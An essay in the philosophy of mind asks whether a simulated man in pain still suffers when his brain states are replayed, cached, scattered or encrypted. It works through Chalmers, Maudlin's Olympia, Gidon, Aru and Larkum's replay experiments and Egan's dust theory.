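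We can learn little from drowsiness about the last moment before dreamless sleep, which is where a borderline case would be. If a borderline moment occurs, we can't rely on remembering it. Schwitzgebel suggests that introspection and memory may make our experience seem more definite than it was. This is possible, but then sleep can't provide evidence for borderline consciousness either.

Sleep is also a poor model for the replay. When John falls asleep, his brain activity changes, and we can see why his experience would change with it. In the replay, his brain activity stays the same however many of his states the operators load, and even the complete replay consists of the brain states of a man who is wide awake and in pain.

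### Chalmers's fading qualia

Chalmers's argument about silicon chips concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and depends on what a person could notice. In Mogensen's account, a man called Dave is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. We replace his neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same jobs, until nothing biological is left. Chalmers calls the final system Robot and supposes, for the sake of argument, that it has no experience.

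Dave's experience must then either stop suddenly or fade. If it fades, Joe, who is halfway between Dave and Robot, sees dull pink and brown where Dave sees bright red and yellow, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. But Joe's parts do everything Dave's neurons did, so he says that the colours are bright and the crowd is loud, and he has no way to notice his mistake. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that a rational person whose brain is working properly could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that Robot is conscious after all. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's brain isn't working properly, since his introspection has gone badly wrong. Assuming otherwise presupposes that only functional organisation matters, which is the point in dispute.

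The same problem arises if the operators give each simulated neuron its own lookup table, because these tables respond to disturbances just as the original neurons would. If John's pain faded as the operators added the tables, he would still believe he was in agony while feeling only a dull ache. Chalmers's argument is therefore a serious objection to the view that consciousness fades under this kind of caching.

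Chalmers's argument has much less force against fading in a replay. His silicon parts respond correctly to all inputs, and a recording does not. When John cries out in a loaded state, the computer copies a cry it computed during the first run. John would need some mental process to notice a change in his pain, and the replay leaves out more and more of his mental processes. The later part of the series therefore contains no rational, properly working person who fails to notice something obvious. So John's unchanging reports don't count against fading, and they don't support it either, because the recording would contain the same cry whatever he felt.

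On Bostrom's view, by contrast, only the quantity of Joe's experience falls. Joe still sees bright red, so his reports are correct and he has no change to notice. Mogensen objects that this leaves the end of the series unexplained, because if the quality of the experience never changes, either Robot is conscious or a vivid experience stops at the last replacement. Bostrom could reply that the last replacement, like all the others, removes only a tiny quantity. This works only if a thousandth of a vivid experience is close to nothing, and Joe's point of view gives us no reason to think so, because the experience is as vivid to him as ever.

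Mogensen appeals to indeterminacy instead. He supposes that Dave's experience is a single pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it is vague how much of the system must be biological for the pattern to count as brain activity. On these assumptions, halfway through the replacement there is no fact about whether Joe has the same vivid experience as Dave, but Joe definitely has no other experience, such as a dull pink that he mistakes for red.

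A gradualist could say the same about John, where the vague question would be whether the machine is still performing the computation. On one common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Suppose each acceptable definition of "performing the computation" sets a maximum number of loaded steps, and these maximums are spread evenly from 40,000 to 60,000. A run with 45,000 loaded steps then counts as performing the computation on three quarters of the definitions. On a version of the theory with degrees of truth, the statement that John is in pain is 0.75 true, but this doesn't mean his pain is at three-quarters strength.

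Each acceptable definition puts the end of John's pain at an exact step, so on this theory it is still true that some conversion is the last one to leave him in pain. But it is not true of any particular conversion that it is the last.

### The boundary nobody can find

Even if we examine every conversion and find nothing special about any of them, one of them could still end John's pain. In a lottery with 100,000 tickets and one winner, we can be 99.999 percent sure that any given ticket will lose. Similarly, if the pain is equally likely to end at any of the 100,000 conversions, we should be 99.999 percent sure that any given conversion won't end it. Each step of the argument looks almost certain, but the small chances of error add up to 100 percent.

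A gradualist can answer that we know a ticket will win because the lottery has rules, but have no such reason to believe in a boundary. But someone does have a reason if they think that every run either is or isn't conscious, and that only the complete replay clearly isn't, because the answer must then change somewhere. In a footnote, Bostrom allows for an exact boundary between systems that have some experience and systems that have none, which is compatible with his fractions.

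Williamson argues that hidden boundaries come from how we use words, but how we use words can't settle whether a man is in agony. A hidden boundary for pain would need some other source, perhaps a law connecting experience with computation. Such a law could be true even if it seemed arbitrary to us.

Gradualists can't appeal to our failure to find a boundary, because we would also fail to find one that existed but was hidden. They have to argue that any line would be arbitrary, and a good enough reason for drawing it in one particular place would defeat that argument.

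## The view that experience stops where live causation stops

An obvious reason to draw the line at replay is that each state then stops depending on the one before. If John Smith's pain consists in the parts of his brain acting on one another, he suffers each time a machine calculates that activity, but copying the stored results adds no further pain.

This view combines the idea that each state must actually bring about the next with the idea that the next state would have been suitably different if the present one had been. Both are true of an ordinary run and neither is true of a replay, but philosophers and neuroscientists have invented machines that satisfy only one, so anyone who holds the view must decide which idea matters.

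### Chalmers on running a computation

Chalmers's account of implementation supports the second idea. Putnam argued that even a rock implements every computation of a certain simple kind, because we can label its successive states to match. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that such labels capture only a trace, the list of states a machine goes through on one run.

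Suppose a machine's rules lead from A to B, from B to A, from C to D and from D to E. To implement this machine, even a system that only ever alternates between A and B must be one that would go to D if it were in C. Its transitions must also be reliable. A sequence of states that happens to come out right once is not a computation, just as an attraction between two bodies that occurred only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, would not be a law of gravity.

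The sealed simulation raises a difficulty here because it has no inputs. Chalmers found that even his stricter definition is easy to satisfy when a machine has no inputs and its states have no inner structure. Any system satisfies it if it contains a clock, which reliably ticks through a sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For the three-unit network, we label seven successive ticks 100, 010, 101 and so on when the dial is at 1, and then repeat the labels. When the dial is at 2, we label every tick 000. The clock and dial then satisfy the definition, because each of the network's eight states reliably leads to the right successor.

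Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, deals with this by treating a state as a list of values and requiring a separate part of the system for each value. In the three-unit network, separate parts must hold the values of a, b and c, and all eight combinations must lead to the right successors. The clock fails because no part of it corresponds to unit a. The replay has a memory location for each unit, but it fails because the next recorded state overwrites any change a technician makes. Under this definition, a machine with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values must satisfy at least 10^1000 requirements, one for every possible state.

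So a replay does not run the computation. That alone doesn't show that a replay is unconscious, because Chalmers's thesis is that the right computation is sufficient for a mind, and something might have experiences for another reason. The view that experience stops at the replay also requires that computation, or something very like it, be necessary for experience.

### Olympia and the idle copies

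In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a machine that runs a program while doing almost nothing. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, starts from three claims:

1. Some program is such that any machine running it on the right data has a certain experience, such as a toothache, while it runs.
2. Nothing has an experience unless it performs some nontrivial computation.
3. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it. An inert object that never interacts with a system therefore can't affect what the system feels.

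Maudlin argues that these claims can't all be true. Suppose a Turing machine called Klara runs the toothache program. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one place at a time. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara can be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system.

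He first rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. If the program returns to a trough, he adds a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same value. Klara now moves steadily from left to right, filling some troughs, emptying others and leaving the rest alone.

A much simpler device can do that. Maudlin replaces Klara with an arm that carries a hose along the row. Where Klara would empty a trough, the arm strikes a rod that opens the drain. Where a trough should not receive water, a barrier diverts the flow. The arm would do the same things whatever the troughs contained, so it is a replay. Maudlin agrees that it performs no nontrivial computation, and by the second claim it has no toothache.

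He then restores the missing alternatives. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the water level the normal run produces there. A chain connects the float to a wooden block jammed in the gears of a complete copy of Klara, frozen in the state Klara would be in at that trough. The passing arm releases the latch. The float stays still if the water is at the expected level. Otherwise it moves and pulls out the block, and the copy takes over while the arm stops. Another copy sits at the end of the row to continue the program.

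Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It gives the right result for any starting arrangement of full and empty troughs, so he counts it as running the toothache program, and by the first claim it has a toothache. But in the normal run, no float moves, no chain tightens and no gear turns in any of the copies. Only the arm is active, and it has no toothache on its own. By the third claim, adding motionless machinery can't give it one.

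Maudlin uses a pinball table to argue that the activity can be the same even if the alternatives are different. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them changes where it could have gone if we had launched it differently.

He also imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara. It touches nothing, but it would jam the copy if the wooden block came out. With the metal in place, Olympia could no longer respond correctly if conditions were different, so a computationalist must say that the toothache is gone. In another version, the chains slowly rust from one run to the next until they would snap if a float pulled them. On this view, the toothache must disappear at some point, even though the same events happen in every run.

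The rusting chains resemble the sorites series, and gradualism solves part of the puzzle. If the chains weakened one at a time, Olympia would lose its alternatives one at a time, and the toothache could fade rather than stop suddenly. But the toothache would still depend on chains that nothing ever pulls, which is what Maudlin finds unbelievable.

Maudlin makes the same point about living brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firing. Between the two periods, a synapse that played no part in either one broke. Someone who thinks experience depends on computational structure must allow that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second. Maudlin thinks no neuroscientist should take that possibility seriously.

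### Removing the unused branches

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) imagines a robot, R1, looking at a red square, and assumes that its program gives it an experience of bright red. We know in advance what the camera will receive, so we know which way the program will go at each branch. We delete the branches it won't take, one at a time, until we have R2, which can only go through one fixed sequence of states. If R1 sees red and R2 doesn't, then at some point the robot's experience changed because we deleted instructions it was never going to use.

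We can do the same to the three-unit network. Suppose the computer has separate lookup tables for each of its seven steps, with four rows for unit a and two each for b and c. That makes 56 rows. An undisturbed run uses three rows at each step, or 21 in all, so we can delete the other 35 one at a time without changing any value in the run. The remaining rows give seven values for each unit, which are the same values as in the recording.

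After the deletions, each state still triggers the next, provided the computer checks the present state before using a row. If any unit is flipped, the computer will find no instruction and stop, so the network can no longer respond correctly to interference. But it becomes a replay only when we remove the checks as well. Someone who cares about actual causation can therefore accept all 35 deletions and object only to removing the checks.

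Chalmers objected to Bishop that R1 is sensitive to its input, while R2 behaves like a clockwork toy. Bishop responds by imagining a fault between R1's camera and the memory that holds the camera's image. The memory now shows a red square whatever is in front of the robot, so R1 is no longer sensitive to the camera's input either, yet the fault gives us no reason to think R1's experience has changed.

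He is right about the fault, but the fault leaves the rest of the robot unchanged. If a technician altered the stored image, the remaining parts of R1 would still respond. The deletions remove responsiveness inside the robot, where Chalmers's definition requires it.

Muhlestein's *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* uses the term "counterfactual sensitivity" for a system's ability to respond correctly to arbitrary inputs. A system has it fully only if every component would work as designed on any valid input, so a single deletion ends full sensitivity. Few people would accept that one faulty neuron could end a person's consciousness, so a defender of Chalmers must either let sensitivity come in degrees or require it only for some important range of disturbances.

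### Whether unused parts belong to the system

Some people accept the result that Maudlin finds absurd. In a mailing-list discussion of Olympia, Maloney (*Re: Implementation*, 1999) argued that we must consider a machine's entire physical structure, including its idle parts, because those parts help to determine which program it is running. Another participant, Marchal, asked how an experience during a single run could need a block that does nothing in that run. Another message headed *Re: Implementation* rejected Maudlin's third claim outright, arguing that Olympia's extra machinery is there to make the machine respond correctly to other data, so we can't treat it as irrelevant objects that happen to be nearby.

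Idle parts certainly matter to some properties. A building with sprinklers is safer than one without them, even if it never catches fire, because safety concerns what would happen in a fire. Maudlin grants that intelligence looks more like this than a toothache does, since a toothache is an event that happens at a particular time. (He doubts that the distinction saves a computational theory of intelligence. If it did, Olympia would solve a problem intelligently without the pieces of metal and stupidly with them, while producing the same answer in the same way.)

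Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep computationalism without making idle parts important. As Klein describes the problem, consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure. His solution is to explain implementation in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies such as the fragility of a glass. The glass is fragile because of what it is made of, regardless of what stands beside it. On Klein's account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. Olympia's frozen copies are therefore unnecessary and can't make the difference between computing and not computing.

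This account seems right about the pieces of metal. Whether it implies that a replay computes depends on which tendencies count. A memory location in a replay tends to take whatever value the disk supplies, while in an ordinary run the same location changes in response to the simulated neuron's neighbours. If the second tendency is the relevant one, the replay isn't computing. But in that case Klein's account still requires the working parts to be sensitive to one another, and removes only the requirement for idle backup machinery.

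Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and an actual computation. An algorithm is a method that covers every possible input, while a computation is a change from a particular input to a particular output. If experience depends on the actual computation, it need not depend on alternatives that belong only to the algorithm. The rusting chains then need not affect experience, but we still have to explain why the arm's movement along the troughs isn't also a computation. To exclude it, we have to look at how the machine gets from one state to the next.

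Meeker raises a more technical objection in *Re: Maudlin's argument*, arguing that Olympia requires a classical world because in the quantum world the alternatives always have some probability of occurring. But Maudlin notes that the pinball example would work just as well in a world of solid, inert matter. Anyone who thinks that running a program is enough for a toothache should expect it to be enough in that world too.

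### Replaying activity in a living brain

Olympia is a replay with added alternatives. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes an experiment in which scientists replay activity in an ordinary living brain. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every nerve impulse in her brain. The paper's working hypothesis is that this firing causes her experience.

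The scientists then use voltage clamps to force each neuron to repeat its recorded activity. A voltage clamp is an amplifier that injects whatever current is needed to hold a cell at a chosen voltage, so it overrides signals from other neurons. Laboratories already use them on single cells. The participant presses the button again because the clamps also control the neurons that move her finger. The scientists then disconnect the neurons in stages while the replay continues.

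| Stage | What the scientists do | What follows if the experience first disappears here |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Force every neuron to repeat its recorded activity | The same firing can occur with the experience or without it |
| Disconnection | Use light to block every synapse | Synapses matter to experience even when they have no effect on firing |
| Surgery | Cut the visual cortex free but leave it in place | A cut matters, although blocking the same connections did not |
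| Removal | Keep the visual cortex alive somewhere else | The distance between brain regions matters |

Anyone who thinks that the experience survives all four stages must accept that it also survives further cuts, until each neuron is alone in a different place. The result is again Zuboff's scattered brain, except that here the scientists break the causal connections at the start, when they put the clamps on. From then on, no neuron affects another's firing, and the later stages only make this easier to see.

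People who think experience needs live causation will say that experience ends at the replay. They must reject the hypothesis that firing alone causes consciousness, but this seems a minor concession, because they can still say that firing matters when neurons cause one another to fire. According to Gidon and colleagues, integrated information theory also implies that consciousness is lost at the replay. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field imply that it is lost at the surgery or removal, when the shape of the field changes.

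Many other theories give no clear reason to think experience stops at any point. Recurrent processing theory, for example, connects consciousness with feedback between areas of the cortex. If feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, a replay can reproduce its effects. Gidon, Aru and Larkum found that even their own theory, which concerns how certain cells in the cortex combine signals, doesn't settle whether experience stops. They suspect that other theorists might add a causal requirement just to avoid concluding that a scattered brain is conscious.

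They compare the brain with other organs. If we recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and replayed it, the heart would still pump blood, and a replayed stomach would still digest food. They ask why a replayed brain should not also produce experience.

Whether experience stops when live causation stops depends on whether experience is something the brain produces, as a heart produces a flow of blood, or consists in the way the brain's parts affect one another. If two people each play a recording of one side of a conversation, an eavesdropper hears the same words as in the original, but neither person is answering the other. A replay can therefore preserve all the individual events and lose something that depended on their causes, though the example doesn't show that experience depends on causes in the same way.

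The dispute could have practical consequences. Blind patients can see flashes and even colours when electrodes stimulate their visual cortex, and engineers might hope to improve this artificial vision by controlling more neurons. If experience needs neurons to influence one another, more control would, past some point, reduce what the patient sees. Depending on which side is right, scientists who replayed the brain activity of an animal in agony would either be torturing it or studying an animal as unconscious as one under deep anaesthesia.

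Gidon and colleagues think a replay experiment could distinguish the two possibilities, but it is hard to see what result would. A participant under complete replay will press the button whatever she feels. If the scientists clamp only the visual cortex, the rest of her brain receives the same signals as usual, so she will say and remember that she saw green.

### A clamp that does nothing

In their second paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon, Aru and Larkum replaced the imagined participant with a computer model of five neurons, labelled a to e. The neurons form a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it. Two input nodes, one leading to neuron a and the other to neuron b, represent the relay between the eyes and the visual cortex. A green light switches on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. A red light makes only b fire, and a blue light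 makes only a fire.

The researchers recorded the voltage of every neuron under green light. They then considered two ways of replaying it. One simply overwrites each neuron's voltage and ignores what the network is doing. The other uses a simulated voltage clamp that compares each neuron with the recording and injects current only if they differ. With this second method, the amount of interference depends on the light:

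- In darkness, the clamp supplies the whole of the missing input, and the network fires as it did under green light.
- Under red light, b receives its normal input, so the clamp supplies only the input that a lacks.
- Under green light, every neuron already matches the recording, and the clamp injects no current at all.

The green case matters most, because the neurons drive one another exactly as they did before anyone attached the clamp. But if the light had been red, the clamp would have forced the network to respond as if the light were green. Gidon, Aru and Larkum call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes every alternative response without affecting what the neurons do.

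Readers can attach the clamp to any computation they think is sufficient for an experience, so the argument doesn't require believing that five neurons can see green. If the experience requires the computation, and the computation requires the alternatives, then switching on an idle amplifier can weaken or end the experience. The paper presents this as a paradox for the view that consciousness arises from computation, and suggests that the physical dynamics of living brains may matter instead.

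Gidon and colleagues argue that the clamp is part of the network's computation, against the possible objection that it is a separate piece of equipment. In their example of a Turing machine, a device that corrects every departure from a recorded sequence changes which states the machine can reach, so it becomes part of the rule that takes the machine from one state to the next. They contrast this device with glasses that make everything look green. The glasses also prevent the wearer from responding to red light, but they leave the organisation of the brain unchanged, much like the fault in Bishop's robot.

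Neurons in a real brain are noisy, so the clamp would almost always be correcting small deviations. The simulation of John Smith is deterministic and has no such noise. Its operators could add a program that compares each new state with the recording and corrects any difference. In an undisturbed rerun, this program would never correct anything, but it would still prevent any technician from changing what John's brain did next.

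Proponents of integrated information theory accept the apparent paradox. They hold that consciousness depends on the full range of effects that a system's parts could have on one another, so a brain could be conscious even while all its neurons were silent. The clamp greatly reduces that range, and so reduces consciousness. Gidon and colleagues find this just as counterintuitive as the functionalist's conclusion, but they acknowledge that it doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns what a system is and not just what it does at a given moment.

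They also compare the clamp with a device that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. Jones has decided to commit an immoral act, and someone secretly puts a monitor in his brain that will force him to do it if he changes his mind. Jones goes ahead on his own, and the monitor never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise. If the monitor were a counterfactual eraser, a functionalist might have to say that Jones acted voluntarily but with little or no consciousness.

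### Bringing about the next state or being able to respond

Olympia and the idle clamp pull apart the two ideas behind the causal view.

| System | Does each state actually bring about the next? | Would the system respond correctly to a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Yes | Yes |
| Complete replay | No | No |
| Olympia with working copies | No, the arm ignores the water | Yes |
| Network with an idle clamp | Yes | No |
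| Network with only its 21 used rows | Yes | No, it stops |

If experience depends on the ability to respond correctly, Olympia has a toothache and the network with the idle clamp has lost whatever experience it had. If it depends on actual causation, Olympia has no toothache and the network keeps whatever experience it had. The second view is easier to believe because it makes experience depend on what happens rather than on machinery that never moves.

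Maudlin comes close to this position. In a footnote on Zuboff's story, he says that the cartridges destroy the program, because each neuron would now fire regardless of what the others did. But he thinks Olympia shows that preserving the program isn't enough, and that we must also consider the active causal connections. He leaves open the possibility that a conscious system also needs computational structure. That requirement is hard to combine with his third claim, because switching on the idle clamp destroys the structure while the network's activity stays the same.

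The causal version has its own difficulties. Under one well-known account, A causes B only if B would not have happened without A. With the clamp switched on, each neuron would have fired anyway, so by this account the neurons no longer cause one another to fire. Gidon and colleagues instead use a mechanistic account, in which causation depends on the physical process that actually occurs. There are independent reasons to prefer something like this account. For example, a gunman who kills someone has caused the death even if a second gunman was waiting in case he missed.

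A replay also contains causation. When the computer's counter moves from 57 to 58, it makes the disk deliver the next state, which changes the voltages in memory. A defender of the causal view must therefore say that the causation has to run through the simulated brain itself, so that the state of one neuron helps to produce the next state of another. That requirement is reasonable if experience consists in neural interaction, but someone who denies this will see no special reason to require this particular route.

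### Applying the view to partial caching

On the causal view, there are many small boundaries in the series where the operators load more and more of John's 100,000 states, provided each state is computed or loaded as a whole. Each computed state has a causal link to the one before it and each loaded state lacks one, so no case is unclear.

It is still vague how many linked steps in a row a pain needs. If it needs 300, the length of Pöppel's moment, the operators could abolish John's pain by loading every 300th state, only 333 of the 100,000, because no stretch of computation would be long enough. If they instead loaded the first 99,700 states, John might still feel a moment of pain at the end, because the remaining computation would be just long enough.

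It is hard to believe that copying 333 states, each identical to the one the computer was about to calculate, could spare a man ten seconds of agony. A defender who replies that very short interruptions don't matter would have to say how long an interruption can be, and how many can occur in a row, before they do.

The loss becomes graded when the operators load only part of each state. In the three-unit network, suppose the computer loads one unit from the recording at every step and calculates the other two. A third of the values come from the disk, whichever unit it loads, but the effects are very different:

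- If the computer loads c, units a and b still influence each other. When a technician flips any unit, the effect passes back and forth between a and b forever.
- If the computer loads a or b, it breaks the loop. The effect of any flip disappears within three steps.

So the percentage of loaded values is a poor measure of how much live causation remains. It matters more which values the operators load, because some carry the influence of many others. In John's brain, loading a million impulses with little effect might leave his pain almost unchanged, while loading far fewer at a critical junction might isolate whole regions from one another. The same is true when a cartridge gradually takes over the signals between two half-brains. Gradualists can therefore measure how much influence remains live, though nobody knows how much an experience needs.

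### Which shortcuts preserve the experience

The causal view allows neuron-sized lookup tables, because the simulated neurons still act on one another through them.

Memoizing whole brain states is a harder case. Taken literally, Chalmers's definition allows it, because the memory still has a separate location for every neuron and the machine responds correctly to any change. The unused update rule has much the same role as Olympia's frozen copies, but unlike Olympia's arm, the computer uses the present state to find the next one. Someone who requires only that one brain state bring about the next can accept this, while someone who requires neurons to act on one another will reject it and say that John's pain occurred only when the computer filled the table.

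The two groups also disagree about Hashlife, because a stored jump depends on the present state but replaces all the steps in between. Repeatedly applying a two-step rule is less of a problem, because each remaining state still depends on the one before it and the combined rule still reflects how the units affect one another. The djinn's formula fails under both versions of the view, because the man's pain at one moment does not help cause his cry at the next.

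On this view, distance and delay between machines make no difference to experience as long as the machines exchange messages. Maudlin considers a machine that runs one cycle every thousand years and lies in scattered pieces for the other 999. He finds it very odd that such a machine could have an experience, but he can't turn this into an objection. Stretches of simulation that Time Warp runs and then cancels also produce experience on this view, but a set of drives holding John's recorded states does not, however close together the drives are.

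## The view that nothing is lost, even in a stored or scattered record

If John Smith still suffers when his recorded states sit on separate drives, then no alteration ended his pain, and people who hold this view don't have to identify one that did. They accept that the complete replay is as painful as the first run.

People who hold this view start from what John could notice. Five seconds into the run, his brain state includes the pain he feels now, his memory of the pain a moment ago and his dread of more. All of this consists of values in the computer's memory, which are the same whether the computer calculated them or copied them from a disk. If what he feels at each moment depends on the content of his state, and his sense of time passing depends on how those contents fit together, then loading a state instead of calculating it leaves out nothing that matters to him.

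Even in an ordinary run, the computer calculates a state, holds it unchanged in memory for a while, and then calculates the next. In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a simulated man wonders whether his thoughts occur during the calculation or while the finished state is held in memory. If thoughts occur while a finished state is held, it is hard to see why it should matter how the state got into memory, or whether it is in memory or on a disk.

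Scattering the states also removes their order in time, but we may be able to recover it from the states themselves. If someone shuffled John's recording, we could take any state, apply the update rule and look for the state that matches the result. His memories would help too, because a state in which he remembers four seconds of pain comes later than one in which he remembers three. The three-unit network has no such memories. Its seven recorded states are all the patterns except 000, and without the update rule they could form a loop in 720 different orders. So a defender must say either that a brain's memories are enough to fix the order, or that the update rule somehow belongs to the record even if nobody stores it.

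### Counting to ten out of order

Egan's simulated man is a "Copy" of Paul Durham, who scanned his own brain so that he could experiment on a simulation of it. The Copy lives in a virtual flat in Sydney and, according to the prologue, runs seventeen times slower than real time. Durham asks him to count to ten at one-second intervals while the computer changes how it simulates him. A second Copy runs normally as a control, and neither Copy knows which one he is.

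In the first experiment, Durham lengthens the gap between complete descriptions of the Copy's state from one millisecond to five, then ten, and eventually ten thousand. At that point, the computer produces no complete state between the beginning and end of the count. The Copy still hears himself say every number, and when he prods a cut on his arm, it stings. He will remember the sting because the final state includes the memory, but he thinks pain is more than the memory of it. He struggles to imagine how billions of partial results could add up to the experience itself.

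In the second experiment, Durham returns to one-millisecond gaps, so the count has 10,000 states, and changes the order in which the computer produces them. In one trial it works backwards from the last state. In another it produces the odd-numbered states and then the even ones, and later it takes every tenth, twentieth or hundredth state in successive sets. Finally, it produces all 10,000 in a pseudo-random order. The Copy counts steadily every time. During these trials Durham can show him only recordings, not live events, because a late state produced first would have to contain memories of things that have not yet happened outside.

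According to SuperSummary's study guide, a more radical trial scatters the Copy across thousands of groups of processors around the world, and across time, and he still notices nothing. He concludes that his moments don't need a computer to put them in order. He thinks that if they can form a single experience across all those machines, they could do so across any events anywhere that contain the right pattern. These events are the "dust", and under the dust theory every mind whose moments occur somewhere among them is real.

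The web page *Dust* objects that nobody could calculate the Copy's last state, with its memories of the count, without first calculating the states that gave rise to those memories. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees that skipping those states would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests that the computer could work through them in some obscure code before producing the final state in its ordinary form. But then the Copy has already gone through the whole count in the right order, and someone who thinks experience needs live causation can say that the Copy experienced the count then.

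Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines his final state regardless of the order of calculation. The Copy would report having counted smoothly even if he had felt nothing while counting.

Some readers told Egan that a series of states can be conscious only if each state really causes the next. He replies that the central idea of the dust theory is that causality is nothing more than correlation between states. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume have held similar views, but Egan's answer doesn't clearly cover a replay. On a simple version of Hume's view, one event causes another if events of the second kind regularly follow events of the first kind. In an ordinary run of the three-unit network, 111 always follows 110. In a replay, it does so only if nobody interferes. So someone who thinks the replay is conscious must say that the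 correlations within one undisturbed run are enough.

A contributor to the discussion *getting over dust theory* ignores the theory because nobody could interact with a mind whose states are scattered through space and time. This is a good practical reason to ignore such minds, but it doesn't show that they have no experiences.

### A universe that nobody has to run

The dust theory still requires events of some kind. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every system mathematics can describe exists in the same sense as our own universe, which is one such system. A starting state and an update rule describe a system of this kind. They fix every later state, just as the definition of pi fixes its digits, whether or not a computer works them out. On this view, running a simulation lets us observe the simulated people but doesn't make them conscious.

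Regehr chooses this answer at the end of *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*. He lists five others that he doesn't believe, including that self-awareness is an ill-defined idea, that it relies on quantum effects we can't simulate, and that it comes from souls given by God. He also likes Tegmark's view because it holds that the equations of our universe aren't special, which removes the puzzle of why they would be.

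One commenter objects that we learn nothing from this about the simulation in front of us. If I punch you and want to know whether it hurt, it doesn't help to know that the multiverse contains every possible painful punch. Regehr could reply that a simulation is only a window onto the pain, so it makes no sense to ask whether the computer produced any. But mathematics might also describe a living brain, so by the same reasoning the brain would be only a window too.

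Moravec accepts something very close to this. He thinks that a simulated person's suffering already exists in an abstract world, and that people who run the simulation are only looking at it, like readers of a sad novel. In his view, torturing a living person is worse only because physical actions have irreversible consequences that spread and that we have to live with. He allows that even a physical enclosure full of people in agony might be no more wicked than fiction if nothing ever got out.

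That would make case A, in which the living John is tortured and then completely restored, nearly harmless. Most of us are far more certain that case A is wrong than we could be of any theory about which universes exist, and I think this is a strong reason to reject Moravec's version.

The forum post *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?* treats the belief that simulations nobody runs contain conscious people as roughly equivalent to Tegmark's view. But someone who thinks John suffers in a recording needn't accept Tegmark's view, because they can require that the recording actually exist.

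### The rock and the playbook

Putnam's argument about rocks is a problem even for this more modest view. The atoms in a rock are always moving, so we can assume that it is never in the same physical state twice. Call its states at seven successive moments r1 to r7. If we label r1 "100", r2 "010" and so on, the rock goes through the same states as the three-unit network. If we watch for another seven moments, we can let "100" mean "r1 or r8", and continue in the same way. With different labels, the same rock could go through the states of John's brain while he is in agony or on holiday.

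Moravec accepts this as well. He says the jostling of atoms in a rock is, with the right "playbook", the operation of a self-aware mind, although we will probably never find that reading among the vast number of meaningless ones. Anyone who finds this absurd but still thinks the replay is conscious needs to explain how the replay differs from the rock. Chalmers's requirement that a system respond correctly to changes doesn't distinguish them, because it excludes both.

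A better reply is that all the information about John's brain would be in the playbook. To read his ten seconds in a rock, we would have to write a complete brain state beside each of 100,000 rock states, which would make the playbook as large as the recording itself. We would use the rock only to keep our place in the sequence.

To read a computer's memory, we need only a much shorter guide to which bytes represent which synapses. The same guide works for every state, including those that never occur, and for a replay. Even if someone shuffles all 100,000 states, a list of their correct order takes up only about 190 kilobytes. So a defender can say that a recording contains John's experience, because a short guide is enough to find it there, and that the rock does not contain it.

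This reply is good, but it leads to another sorites argument. The operators could move John's recorded states from the disk to the playbook one at a time, leaving a meaningless mark in place of each. At first the disk holds his states, and at the end it is no better than the rock. No particular deletion seems to make the difference.

### Why experience is orderly

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, although he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He objects mainly that our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contains observers is real, for every arrangement with uniform laws there should be billions in which the observers are surrounded by chaos.

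Chaotic histories quickly come to outnumber orderly ones. Suppose that at each moment the world can either carry on as before or go wrong in one way. After twenty moments, there are about a million possible histories, and only one of them is orderly throughout. The real world could go wrong in far more ways, and we have been watching it for much longer.

Moravec (1999), in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, answers that we are most likely to find ourselves in universes that need the least initial information. A few simple laws take less information to specify than a long list of unrelated events. Regehr similarly assumes that the multiverse somehow discourages complexity, and one suggestion in the discussion *getting over dust theory* is that lawful simulations contain a higher density of observers. Any of these might solve the problem, but none is part of the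 dust theory, and Egan's objection still holds if every arrangement counts equally.

This objection applies only to people who think every possible sequence exists. Someone can think John suffers in a recording the operators actually made without thinking that every recording they could have made also exists.

### A record that nobody can read

The last two cases in *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* test whether a record must be readable. In case D, the operators encrypt each of John's saved states with AES, a standard cipher, and load the encrypted states into memory one after another. They have lost the key, which is much shorter than a state, and only one key gives a valid result. In case E, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the whole record, and never reuse any part of it.

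The post says case E amounts to writing random bytes to memory, which surely can't harm anyone. But without the key, there is no practical way to tell case D from case E, and case D seems to be just the replay in a different data format.

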